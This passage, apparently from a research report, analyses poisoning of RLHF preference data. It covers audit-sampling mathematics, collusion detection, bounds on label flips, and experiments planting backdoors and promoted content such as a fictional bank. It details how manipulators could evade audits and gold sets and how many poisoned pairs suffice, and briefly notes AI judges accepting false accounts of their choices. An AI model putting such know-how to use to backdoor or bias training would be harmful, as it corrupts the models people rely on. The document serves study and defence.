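Software might make up for some of these weaknesses. In their relabelling test on Skywork's gold pairs, Liu and colleagues also tried language models working alone, which matched the original labels least often:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
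| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Without the examples, the combination improved on people alone by six points on objective pairs and only one point on subjective pairs. That fits the idea that a model helps most when there is a fact to look up. But the comparison also favours AI assistance, because the annotators had used AI notes and chatbots to produce the original gold labels. If a chatbot repeated a mistake and the annotator accepted it both times, the mistake would count as agreement.

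The figures also give a rough estimate of the number of false alarms. Suppose an AI reviewer flags every subjective label it disagrees with, and someone has reversed 50 labels out of 10,000. At the 63 percent agreement rate, it would flag about 32 of the reversed labels and almost 3,700 honest ones. Even at 84 percent, it would flag 42 reversed labels and about 1,600 honest ones. A person would then have to check the flagged labels and would have the same difficulty telling a false label from an unusual opinion.

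AI judges match human verdicts most often when people agree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a model matched the human verdict on a two-way scale 93 percent of the time when all five people agreed, and less often as agreement fell. Personal questions are harder. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a model that could read background information about each participant predicted clear preferences only 59.6 percent of the time, and Skywork's reward models averaged 58.8 percent. Asking a second model may not help much. The models in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time, well above the human rate, but that could reflect shared biases as much as accuracy.

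Skywork's agreement rates can't show whether reviewers defer to an AI. A direct test would give some reviewers deliberately wrong advice and compare them with reviewers who got no advice. The passage task in Wen and colleagues' study resembles the first half of that test, because every evaluator read a model's argument for its answer. Even before RLHF, the evaluators approved 41 to 47 percent of the model's wrong answers. But no comparison group judged the answers without an argument, so we can't tell how many of those errors the arguments caused.

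AI reviewers can defer to people too. Wu had 15 models choose between two answers and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false account in 4 to 33 percent of trials. When the experimenter instead described the choice correctly but called the other answer much better and urged the model to reconsider, the median rate of giving in was 91 percent across the 13 models with usable data. A reviewer who argues with such a model until it agrees does not gain a second opinion, and a dishonest reviewer could get its approval the same way.

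### Would people recognise a planted pair?

No published experiment appears to have had people search a preference dataset for manipulated pairs researchers had planted. The closest substitute is the human part of Wu's study, which tested whether annotators notice when someone else reverses a choice they made.

Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of those choices, they were asked to explain their decision on a page that showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. They objected to only 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 people never objected. Some seemed to remember their original choice but did not object, as 69 explanations described the answer they had originally picked. Another 42 praised features of the substituted answer, and 71 were too vague to match to either.

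A reviewer looking for false labels would probably do better than 9 percent. Wu's participants had no reason to suspect tampering and saw only one answer on the explanation page, whereas a reviewer normally sees both. But the participants were checking decisions they had made moments earlier, and a reviewer checking someone else's decision can't rely on memory.

The swaps also resemble label flips but not injected pairs. An attentive reviewer would have good reason to approve an injected pair in which a clear answer praising Northgate beats a muddled one, just as Skywork's automatic filter would likely pass it. More time or better training would not change that. Wen's evaluators provide closer evidence because they judged well-argued text with the wrong conclusion, but their questions had correct answers, and a question like "Which bank is best for me?" may not have one.

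A proper test would mix flipped and injected pairs with honest ones at a known rate, warn some reviewers and not others, and record how many honest pairs they flagged. It should also vary which pairs reviewers see together. A reviewer who sees pairs in random order might approve 20 wins for Northgate spread over many weeks, but become suspicious if the same 20 appeared on one screen.

People have found large numbers of bad labels by reading the data. Wu recounts that fixing a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, changed which answer the ratings favoured in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug by inspecting examples manually, but only months after the dataset's release. If a manipulator reversed 1 label in 200, a reader would have far fewer bad labels to notice.

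## Calculation: what an audit by sampling can find

A developer who can't have people check every label can have them check a random sample. The developer can calculate how many reviews are needed to find manipulation, and how many honest labels the reviewers will flag in the process. The rates in the examples below are illustrative assumptions unless a source is named.

### The sampling formula

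The method comes from quality control, where an inspector tests a random sample and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. The US military first applied it to bullets in World War II, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Let p be the poison rate and s the chance that a reviewer flags a manipulated pair when she sees one. A pair drawn at random then has a chance of p × s of being both manipulated and flagged. If the dataset is much larger than the sample, the chance that this never happens in n reviews is (1 - ps)^n, so the chance of flagging at least one manipulated pair is:

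P = 1 - (1 - ps)^n

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* has a more general version of the formula above, in which a batch passes if the sample contains no more than c defects. Setting c to 0 and replacing p with ps gives the version used here. Vets use this version to look for disease in a herd, with s as the sensitivity of the test, as in AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance*.

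For a 95 percent chance of success, (1 - ps)^n must equal 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3, and when ps is small, the natural logarithm of 1 - ps is about -ps, so n is about 3/(ps).

An audit that finds nothing sets an upper bound on the poison rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. After 300 clean reviews, a perfect reviewer could be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. A dataset of 26 million pairs could still contain almost 260,000 manipulated ones.

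### Three true flags among 111 false ones

Suppose 1 percent of the pairs are manipulated and a reviewer flags 80 percent of the manipulated pairs she sees. Reviewing about 375 randomly chosen pairs then gives a 95 percent chance of flagging at least one manipulated pair. Skywork's annotators could have done that many reviews in a day.

But reviewers also disagree with honest labels. If they flag 30 percent of honest pairs, a fairly optimistic rate given the rater studies, the 375 reviews produce about 3 true flags and 111 false ones. Only 2.6 percent of the flagged pairs are manipulated. The audit meets the formula's standard, but the developer still can't tell which flags are true.

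The formula in *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), assumes no false alarms, and APHIS advises confirming positive results with further tests, for instance at a second laboratory. Preference labels have no equivalent test, because even a large panel can't tell a false label from a minority taste.

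The developer could instead reject the dataset if the total number of flags is too high. A clean dataset would produce about 112 flags in 375 reviews, and the poisoned one about 114. If she rejects any dataset with more than 127 flags, she rejects a clean one about 5 percent of the time and the poisoned one about 7 percent, so the test barely distinguishes the two. Keeping both error rates down to 5 percent would take roughly 91,000 reviews.

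She would also have to know the honest disagreement rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, because the manipulation raises disagreement only from 30 to 30.5 percent. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* describes the same difficulty with tapeworm infections. Its method compares the number of positive tests with a threshold. Anyone who overestimates the false alarm rate sets the threshold too high and may declare an infected region clean.

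### A small attack on a large dataset

Suppose someone has planted 250 manipulated pairs among 26 million, the size of Skywork's training set. Even a reviewer who recognises every manipulated pair and never raises a false alarm needs about 310,000 reviews for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At Skywork's pace of roughly 2,500 labels a week, that would take more than two years.

The reason is that the manipulator has a fixed number of pairs, not a fixed share. APHIS gives an example using a test that detects 86 percent of infected animals. If 10 percent of a large herd is infected, detecting the infection requires testing 33 animals, whatever the herd's size. If 10 animals are infected, it requires testing about 30 percent of the herd, or 59 out of 200 and 300 out of 1,000. If 250 pairs are manipulated, detecting the manipulation requires reviewing about 1.2 percent of the dataset,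 so the number of pairs to review doubles each time a developer doubles the dataset with AI labels.

Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, object that surveys usually assume a perfect test or an infinite population, assumptions they call "virtually always invalid". Assuming an infinite population matters little here, since the sample is a small part of the dataset, but assuming a perfect reviewer matters a lot. If s is 0.8, the audit grows to almost 390,000 reviews, and with 30 percent false alarms it would also flag about 116,000 honest pairs.

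A manipulator can also adapt to the audit. Suppose he knows that the developer will review 375 pairs, that s is 0.8, and that the developer will reject the dataset if it confirms one manipulation. The expected number of manipulated pairs he gets into training is pN × (1 - ps)^n, where N is the size of the dataset. This is highest when p is about 1/(ns), or 0.33 percent, and the audit then misses him 37 percent of the time. In NIST's factory example, the average quality after inspection is likewise worst at an intermediate defect rate, 6 percent, because inspectors reject and sort most of the worst batches. But if 250 pairs are enough for his purpose, he has no reason to manipulate close to 0.33 percent of the dataset.

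### Grouping the checks by contributor

Random audits of single pairs detect manipulation poorly because it is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement, which is much more common. An auditor can do better by checking whether one account disagrees with the gold set unusually often.

Suppose honest accounts disagree with the gold set 30 percent of the time. An account that reverses every label then disagrees 70 percent of the time, because reversal turns matches into disagreements and disagreements into matches. Thirty checks per account separate the two well. If the auditor flags every account with 15 or more disagreements, she flags 1.7 percent of honest accounts and misses 0.6 percent of hostile ones. With 995 honest accounts and 5 hostile ones, she would probably catch all five along with about 17 honest accounts. Another 30 checks on each flagged account should clear nearly all of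 the 17, because each check adds evidence about the account.

A careful manipulator falsifies only some of his labels. If he reverses 5 percent of them, his disagreement rate is 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 70, or 32 percent. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the number of checks needed to tell a rate d₁ from an honest rate d₀. With a 5 percent risk of error each way, it is:

n = [1.645 × (√(d₀(1 - d₀)) + √(d₁(1 - d₁))) / (d₁ - d₀)]²

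For 30 and 32 percent, n is about 5,800 labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* assumes for illustration that an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, so the audit would have to check every label the annotator produced in nearly six weeks.

*How Humans Help LLMs* reaches a similar conclusion about a milder problem, annotators who sometimes label at random. The paper calculates a best case, in which the tester knows exactly what share of people would prefer each answer. On three of four real preference datasets, even that test needs 100 to 500 inspected labels per annotator, because people are closely divided on most of the comparisons. The paper calls this infeasible and adds that a company with enough experts to inspect that many labels could have them do the annotation instead, which raises the problem of who assesses the experts.

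Clearer gold questions greatly reduce the number of checks an audit needs. If honest accounts disagree with the gold set only 5 percent of the time, and falsified labels disagree 95 percent of the time, the number of checks needed to detect the careful manipulator falls from 5,800 to about 350. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that gold questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. In its experiments on Prolific, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual survey checks, which instruct people to pick a particular answer.

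But this assumes he falsifies feedback on clear-cut questions as often as on any others. Someone promoting a bank has no reason to falsify feedback on a question about the capital of France, so he would have a perfect record on a gold set made up of such questions.

### Grouping the checks by topic

The auditor can also pool all accounts' labels on one topic. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 topics with 1,000 pairs each, and several accounts together flipped 200 of the labels on savings. Those flips affect 0.02 percent of the dataset, but they raise disagreement on savings from 30 to 38 percent. The auditor can detect this increase with about 400 checks.

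The number of checks depends on how concentrated the false labels are. The table applies NIST's formula to any group of labels, whether from one account or on one topic:

| Share of the group's labels that someone reversed | Disagreement with trusted reviewers | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 15 |
| 50% | 50% | 63 |
| 20% | 38% | 377 |
| 5% | 32% | 5,800 |
| 1% | 30.4% | 143,000 |

Halving the share roughly quadruples the checks.

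An auditor who doesn't know which topic to suspect needs 400 checks on each of the 1,000 topics, or 400,000 in all. About 50 clean topics would look suspicious by chance, and she would have to check those again. Covering only 20 topics where someone would gain from manipulation, such as savings or vaccines, takes 8,000 checks, or about three weeks at Skywork's pace. NIST quotes Harold Dodge, a founder of acceptance sampling, as similarly recommending more inspection for more important characteristics.

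Honest disagreement also varies by topic. People matched Skywork's gold labels less often on subjective pairs than on objective ones, so a disagreement rate of 38 percent on savings pairs might be normal. The auditor can avoid this problem by checking which way the disagreements go. Suppose each savings pair has one answer that recommends Northgate, and honest people are evenly split. When an honest label and an honest reviewer disagree, the label should favour Northgate about half the time. If someone has flipped 200 labels towards Northgate, every 100 pairs will include 29 disagreements where the label favours the bank and 9 where the reviewer does. About 90 checks are enough to reveal that imbalance, even if the auditor doesn't know the honest disagreement rate. But she has to think of checking for a bias towards Northgate, and her reviewers must have much the same tastes as the annotators.

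Whether to group labels by account or by topic depends on how the manipulators have divided the work. If 100 accounts flip two savings labels each, the topic stands out even though no single account does. An account that reverses everything it sees on hundreds of topics is visible only when labels are grouped by account. The careful manipulator with 5 percent false labels is hard to find by account, but if all his false labels concern savings, 30 checks on his savings labels alone should expose him. An auditor can't do this for every combination of 1,000 accounts and 1,000 topics, so she would have to start from a suspicious topic and check the accounts within it.

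False labels spread thinly across both accounts and topics would escape all of these audits, but they would probably do little to push the model in any particular direction. A manipulator who wants a specific effect therefore has to concentrate his labels somewhere. However, he can concentrate them on something the auditor never thought to group by, such as a secret word at the end of a prompt.

### Estimating reliability without a gold set

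Statisticians can also estimate how reliable annotators are from the labels alone if several people have labelled the same items. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for medical records, where the patient's true answer may be unknown.

In a simple version for preference pairs, the program takes the majority answer on each pair as provisionally correct and measures how often each annotator matches it. It then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to the annotators who matched more often, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. An annotator with estimated accuracy a gets a weight of log(a/(1 - a)), which is 2.2 for someone who is right 90 percent of the time, 0 for someone who guesses, and -0.85 for someone who is right 30 percent of the time. The program counts a vote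 with negative weight as evidence for the other answer, so a lone saboteur can improve the data.

Simulations support this up to a point. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) added up to 40 saboteurs to a pool of 40 normal workers and 5 experts. The probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35 percent of the pool, though results varied more between runs as that share grew. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated colluders who all gave the same randomly chosen label on each task, and found its corrected vote more robust than a plain majority vote. Those colluders answered every task, which is much more visible than working on one topic.

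Colluders defeat the method when they outnumber the honest labelers on a set of pairs. Suppose five people label each savings pair, three of them always choose Northgate, and 73 percent of honest people prefer the other answer. Northgate wins every vote, so the program rates the three colluders as always right and the two honest labelers as right only 27 percent of the time. In the next round it counts the honest votes in reverse. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) warns that a group agreeing on the same wrong answer may, depending on its size, severely affect methods without gold labels.

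A manipulator who labels other topics honestly doesn't need a majority to keep his influence. The account that disagrees 32 percent of the time gets a weight of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for a fully honest account. If the program computes one reliability score per person, his honest labels on other topics offset his false labels on savings.

Unlike most medical records, preference data can contain sincere disagreement with no single correct answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this kind of estimation to preference pairs, then gives more weight in training to the signals it classes as robust. It assumes that each comparison has a true preference to recover. When 27 percent of people sincerely prefer the less popular answer, such a method is likely to score them as unreliable and a patient manipulator on the majority side as excellent.

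Collusion shows in how often annotators agree with each other. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey, notes that colluding workers behave alike. On a question that splits annotators 73 to 27, two honest annotators agree 61 percent of the time, so they would agree on 20 such questions in a row about once in 22,000 cases. Among 1,000 accounts there are almost 500,000 pairs, so if every pair shared 20 such questions, about 20 honest pairs would agree on all 20 by chance. Annotators who consult the same chatbot would agree on all 20 far more often.

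### When the checks aren't independent

The sampling formula holds even if manipulated pairs are clustered, as long as the auditor draws pairs at random from the whole dataset. It no longer holds if the auditor picks a few accounts and reads several labels from each, which auditors may prefer to do. Suppose one account in 100 is hostile and falsifies all its labels, so that p is 1 percent. Drawing 375 labels at random gives a 95 percent chance of detecting manipulation, but reading 25 labels from each of 15 accounts gives at most 15 percent, because the hostile account has to be among the 15. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives a general correction that divides the number of observations by 1 + (b - 1)ρ, where b is the number taken from each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With b at 25 and ρ at 1, the 375 labels count as 15 independent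 observations.

Reviewers' mistakes may not be independent either. An s of 0.8 could mean that each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of noticing each manipulated pair. It could also mean that four teams in five would recognise the trick and the fifth would miss it every time, perhaps because the pairs are fluent and the praise for Northgate looks reasonable. In the second case, the chance of success after 375 reviews is 78 percent, and further reviews cannot raise it above 80 percent.

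Any check that relies on a gold set also assumes that the gold labels are honest. In the earlier example from Skywork's design, an annotator falsified 25 of 40 gold pairs about savings. Honest accounts would disagree with those 40 labels 55 percent of the time and hostile ones 45 percent, so the audit would flag the honest accounts instead of the hostile ones.

An honest gold set fails too if manipulators can recognise it. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* points out that someone with many accounts may work out which tasks are gold standard and answer those properly. He might notice, for instance, that the same pair keeps turning up. His disagreement rate then stays at 30 percent however many checks the auditor makes. She can avoid this by having trusted people judge a random selection of his ordinary labels after he has submitted them, since he can't know in advance which ones she will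 pick. Each of those checks requires a new human judgement, while a gold pair can be reused for every account.

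## Proofs and experiments: how many false labels change a model

Sampling audits get harder as manipulated pairs get rarer, so a developer's risk depends on how few of them a manipulator needs. Researchers have proved limits on that number for a very simple kind of model. The evidence for real language models comes only from experiments, whose results vary a lot with the change the manipulator wants and how the experimenters measure it.

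### What one flip does to a simple model

The proofs concern log-linear policies, which describe each prompt and answer by a list of numbers called features. A feature might record the answer's length or whether it names a bank. Training adjusts the weight given to each feature but doesn't change the features themselves. An answer's score is the weighted sum of its features, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score.

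Each training pair pulls the weights in some direction. The gradient is the vector sum of these pulls and the pull from a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Training ends at the weights where the gradient is zero.

In the savings example, the true label and its reversal pulled the scores in opposite directions, with strengths of 0.27 and 0.73. These strengths always add to 1. If the model were 95 percent sure of A, they would be 0.05 and 0.95. Reversing a label therefore changes the pull by the same amount, whatever the model predicts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves this for DPO with log-linear policies. Each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, b times the difference between the two answers' features, where b is the DPO temperature (β in the first section).

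Now suppose a manipulator wants training to end at one particular policy, the target. With honest labels the pulls don't balance there. They leave a gradient g, and the flips have to cancel it. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than 1, so two of them differ by at most 2 and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2b. The number of flips is then at least:

||g|| / (2b)

Here ||g|| is the length of g. If ||g|| is 20 and b is 0.1, the manipulator needs at least 100 flips. If he accepts a slightly off-target result that leaves a gradient of length 4, he needs at least 80.

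A hundred flips are enough only if the dataset contains 100 pairs whose shifts all have the maximum length and point directly against g. A shift of the same length at 60 degrees to that direction contributes half as much, so the attacker would need 200 of those, and their sideways components would have to cancel. He can flip only the pairs in the dataset, so he cannot reach some targets however many labels he reverses.

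Yang and colleagues also prove a stricter condition that takes the directions into account. Let μ be the greatest similarity between any two shifts, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for parallel lines. With the same ||g|| and b, K flips cannot reach the target exactly if:

10,000 > K + μK(K - 1)

The minimum stays at 100 when μ is 1, but rises to 141 when μ is 0.5 and to 312 when μ is 0.1. This increase probably helps little in practice, because two nearly identical pairs anywhere in a dataset are enough to bring μ close to 1.

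The team checked the mathematics on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They picked seven of 50 pairs to flip and defined the target as the policy those flips would produce. Two search programs then looked for the flips, and both found all seven. Retraining on the flipped data gave a policy 0.224 from the honest one and 0.012 from the target, so the theory predicts the effect of retraining well, at least for log-linear models. Because the researchers derived the target from the flips, the test can't show that seven flips would achieve a target chosen for other reasons.

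### Adding pairs to the dataset

A manipulator has more freedom when injecting new preference pairs than when flipping the labels on existing ones. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many injected pairs are enough to impose a target policy. They assume the manipulator knows the whole dataset and the training method, and can write pairs with any difference in features.

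For training with a reward model, and for single answers rather than long conversations, one of their results is that he never needs more than this number, rounded up:

n = (λw² + 2wN) / 0.278

N is the number of honest pairs, w is the length of the weight vector of the reward model that leads to the target, and λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights small. The constant 0.278 comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. With w and λ both set to 1 for illustration, 4 injected pairs are enough when there is no honest data. With 10,000 honest pairs, the formula gives about 72,000 injected pairs, and with 20,000 it gives about 144,000.

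This upper bound on the number of injected pairs grows in proportion to the honest dataset, and in this example it is seven times the size of that dataset. The term 2wN assumes that every honest pair opposes the target as strongly as possible, which would not be true of any real dataset. In the construction behind the bound, the number of injected pairs depends on the combined strength of the honest pairs' opposition to the target. If honest training already produces an acceptable policy, the manipulator does not need to inject any pairs.

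To show that a large dataset forces a manipulator to inject many pairs, one would need a lower bound that grows with N. Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound for DPO, but it shrinks with N:

n ≥ 2 × ⌈λD² / (2 × 0.278)⌉ - N

D is the distance between the weights of the target and those of the starting model, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The formula leaves out the small error that the manipulator may tolerate. With λ at 1 and D at 10, the first term is 360. A manipulator facing 100 honest pairs needs at least 260 of his own, but with 360 or more honest pairs the bound is zero or negative and sets no minimum. According to the paper, the bound is meaningful only for small datasets or distant targets.

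Yang and colleagues summarise this work as showing that the number of pairs a manipulator needs grows linearly with the dataset. The theorems establish only that such a number is enough. Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO resists manipulation better than reward-model training does when the target is far from the starting model. This comparison relies on the same lower bound, so it doesn't cover large datasets either.

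### What the simple model leaves out

A real language model learns its features as well as its weights, so a flipped savings label could change how the network represents banks in general. Yang and colleagues derive an exact formula for the effect of one flip on such a network's gradient, but that effect changes during training, so there is no fixed list of shifts to choose from. The limit of 2b also no longer applies, because it depended on feature vectors being short.

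Log-linear training also has only one end point, while training a neural network can have many. A manipulator can make his target one of them without any guarantee that training will reach it. If the developer uses a separate reward model, the flipped labels first change its scores, and their effect on the policy depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

Both papers assume the manipulator has complete knowledge of the features, which an annotator or a user wouldn't have. So the 100 flips in the example are not an estimate for any real system. A manipulator with less knowledge would waste some flips, while one flip in a neural network might have a larger effect than the simple model allows.

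### Experiments with annotators and public datasets

The early experiments mostly tested a single dataset at several poison rates. In the study with the secret word "SUDO", Rando and Tramèr trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 42,500 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. They measured the reward model's accuracy, or how often it scored the harmless answer above the harmful one. When the secret word was present, manipulating 0.5 percent of the pairs (212) cut accuracy from 75 to 44 percent, and manipulating 4 percent cut it to about 30 percent. Accuracy on prompts without the secret word held up even when 10 percent of the pairs were manipulated, and the larger model was not clearly more resistant than the smaller one.

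Rando and Tramèr estimate that getting the backdoor into the finished language model takes far more pairs, around 5 percent of the data (roughly 2,100 pairs) for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen harmful answers that the policy happens to write. At the pace of Skywork's annotators, one person would need about nine working days to produce 212 pairs and four months to produce 2,100.

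Fewer than 5 percent of the pairs were enough when the researchers trained for longer or when the manipulator wanted harmful answers on a single topic.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reversed labels to make a model write longer answers. This is the length experiment that Baumgärtner's team recounts. Baumgärtner and colleagues injected pairs equal to 1 to 5 percent of the original dataset, and the trained models then wrote about the chosen name, praising or criticizing it as intended. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models and found that the effect rose with the logarithm of the poison rate and that larger models weren't reliably more resistant.

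In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report that poisoning 0.5 percent of the data was enough to plant a backdoor in 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, if the manipulator picked influential pairs. Methods based on PPO required at least 4 percent. Nika and colleagues reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that DPO is the more resistant method, but they studied what it takes to impose a complete policy, whereas a backdoor leaves most of the policy unchanged.

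These percentages are hard to apply to another dataset. If manipulating 5 percent of 42,500 pairs is enough, an attack on a dataset of 26 million pairs might require the same percentage, which is 1.3 million pairs, or the same number of pairs, about 2,100. An experiment at one dataset size can't show which is correct.

### Votes from ordinary users

Hillel and colleagues separately varied the numbers of manipulated and ordinary examples. Their manipulator is an ordinary user, who has the least power of anyone in these experiments.

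Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it with KTO, the method for single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Ordinary feedback came from the UltraFeedback dataset. The simulated user tried to promote facts about invented creatures and the like, false financial news, and code that skips a security check when connecting to a website. When the user asked Zephyr to flip a coin between two statements, its answer included the one the developer would not want 68 percent of the time, so the user would need about 150 requests to get 100 chances to upvote it.

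The team measured the effect with two tests. In the forced-choice test, the model chose between a true and a false statement, or between safe and unsafe code. In the open-ended test, it answered a question in its own words, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the false claim or the unsafe code. The researchers revised GPT-4o's instructions until its judgments matched their own.

The best-known result comes from the false financial news. With 100 manipulated examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, a poison rate of 1 percent, the model chose the false statement 73 percent of the time. It had done so 34 percent of the time before the manipulation, which therefore accounts for 39 percentage points. The researchers think the high starting point made the test harder for the manipulator, but it also means that the model did not reliably choose the true statement to begin with.

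The open-ended results look quite different. All the rows below describe training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them manipulated:

| What the manipulator promoted | How he did it | Training method | Forced choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Wrote the training examples himself | KTO | 97% | 93% |
| Invented facts | Prompts and votes only | KTO | 65%, up from 5% | No clear change |
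| False financial news | Prompts and votes only | KTO | 81%, up from 34% | No clear change |
| Insecure code | Prompts and votes only | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented facts | Prompts and votes only | DPO | 11% | 5% |

The first row shows that preference training can put a false fact into a model's own answers if the manipulator controls the text. An ordinary user has to teach the model through artificial prompts, and what the model learned from them carried over to a two-option question but mostly not to a plain one. Manipulating 2,000 of 5,000 examples did not change the model's open-ended answers about invented facts and false news. In a preliminary run where half of the 10,000 examples were manipulated, the model gave false answers 16 percent of the time.

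Insecure code was the exception, probably because of what the model could already do. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make an existing habit more common than to replace existing knowledge with something new. The model had presumably seen plenty of code that skips the security check, so the votes only had to make skipping it the default.

Any chatbot can already recommend a bank by name, so the goal of a manipulator promoting Northgate may be closer to the insecure code than to the invented animal. If Northgate were a new bank that the model had never encountered, he would also have to teach the model its name. Nobody has tested either case with user votes.

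The last row of the table gives the DPO results, which the researchers describe as comparable to those with KTO, using the same prompts and data. Their wording leaves it unclear whether 11 percent is the rate at which the model chose the false option or the increase over its starting rate. Even if it is the increase, the rate would be about 16 percent, compared with 65 percent under KTO. The effect persisted under DPO, but it was weaker than the researchers' description suggests.

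These results assume a developer who trains directly on unfiltered votes and uses a model far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The team acknowledges that companies may have safeguards it couldn't evaluate.

### Why forced choice exaggerates the effect

A forced-choice test compares two answers and ignores everything else the model might write. Suppose someone asks a model an open question about the stock market, and it gives a certain false statement 0.1 percent of the time, the matching true statement 0.2 percent, and something else otherwise. If the tester allows only those two statements, the model picks the false one a third of the time.

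Suppose training multiplies the odds of the false statement by 5.4 against every alternative. In the forced choice, its share rises from 33 to 73 percent, close to the change that Hillel and colleagues measured. In open answers, it rises from 0.1 to about 0.5 percent, so a tester who read 100 of them would probably not see the false statement either before or after the manipulation. These probabilities are made up, and listing two options in a question changes the prompt, but the arithmetic shows how the same change in a model can look large in one test and negligible in the other.

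DPO trains a model to raise the winning response's probability relative to the loser's, so the winner's own probability can fall during training. Suppose training cuts the winner's probability from 1 to 0.5 percent and the loser's from 2 to 0.1 percent. The winner was half as likely as the loser and is now five times as likely, but the model writes it half as often as before.

A more recent experiment shows the same gap between preferring an answer and writing it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train two models, one from the Pythia family and one from the Qwen family, on data in which 10 percent of the pairs were manipulated. Before training, the models preferred the manipulator's answer in 6.5 and 1.3 percent of the manipulated pairs; afterwards, they preferred it in 98.7 and 99.6 percent. On new prompts, the manipulated training made the models write the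 kind of answer the manipulator wanted more often, but much less reliably than those figures would suggest. The researchers offer DPO's focus on relative preference as one possible explanation.

The better measure depends on how people use the model. Most users ask open questions, so the open-ended figures better reflect what they would see. But a model that judges between two answers mostly makes forced choices. If a developer used a manipulated model as an AI labeller, a preference that barely shows in its own answers could still decide thousands of labels. This is an inference from the two kinds of test, and none of these experiments tested whether the effect carries over to a second model.

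### Does the percentage matter, or the count?

When Hillel and colleagues added more ordinary feedback and kept the number of manipulated examples the same, the effect weakened only slightly. They conclude that success depends mainly on the number of manipulated examples, not their share of the feedback.

The most thorough evidence for that pattern comes from pretraining, an earlier stage in which a model learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents, before anyone collects preferences. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The false documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

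A hundred such documents had no effect. With 250, the backdoor worked in models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training text.

Souly and colleagues repeated the test in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a secret phrase followed. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on the number of false examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The models still refused harmful requests without the phrase.

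Neither part of the study involved preference labels. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the manipulator's text directly, as in the first row of the table above, where the manipulator wrote the examples. An annotator who can only choose between two existing answers has much less influence over the model. The figure of 250 is therefore not an estimate of how many false labels a manipulator needs. The pattern may still carry over to preference training, but the evidence for that comes from Hillel and colleagues and covers a much narrower range.

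It is also unclear how long such changes last. In a related pretraining experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later steps that turn a pretrained model into a product. Someone manipulating preference data has an advantage because preference training comes late, so less training follows that could weaken the change.

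### Why honest data may not dilute a narrow change

The proofs and experiments seem to contradict each other, because the number of false labels needed to change a model grows linearly in the proofs but stays constant in the experiments. The explanation below is an inference from the published designs, and no experiment has tested it directly.

Nika and colleagues consider a manipulator who wants to impose a complete policy, with the right probability for every answer to every prompt. Honest pairs on any subject may work against him, so he may have to outweigh more of them as their number grows. Souly's team and Hillel's team studied changes to one narrow behaviour, and very few of the clean examples related to it.

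The savings pairs show how much this matters. In the first section's dataset of 10,000 pairs, 200 concerned savings and 146 of those favoured the A-type answer. It takes 47 flips to change the majority:

| Dataset | Pairs about savings | Flips that change the majority | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pairs | 200 | 47 | 0.47% |
| 1 million pairs, with the additions on other topics | 200 | 47 | 0.0047% |
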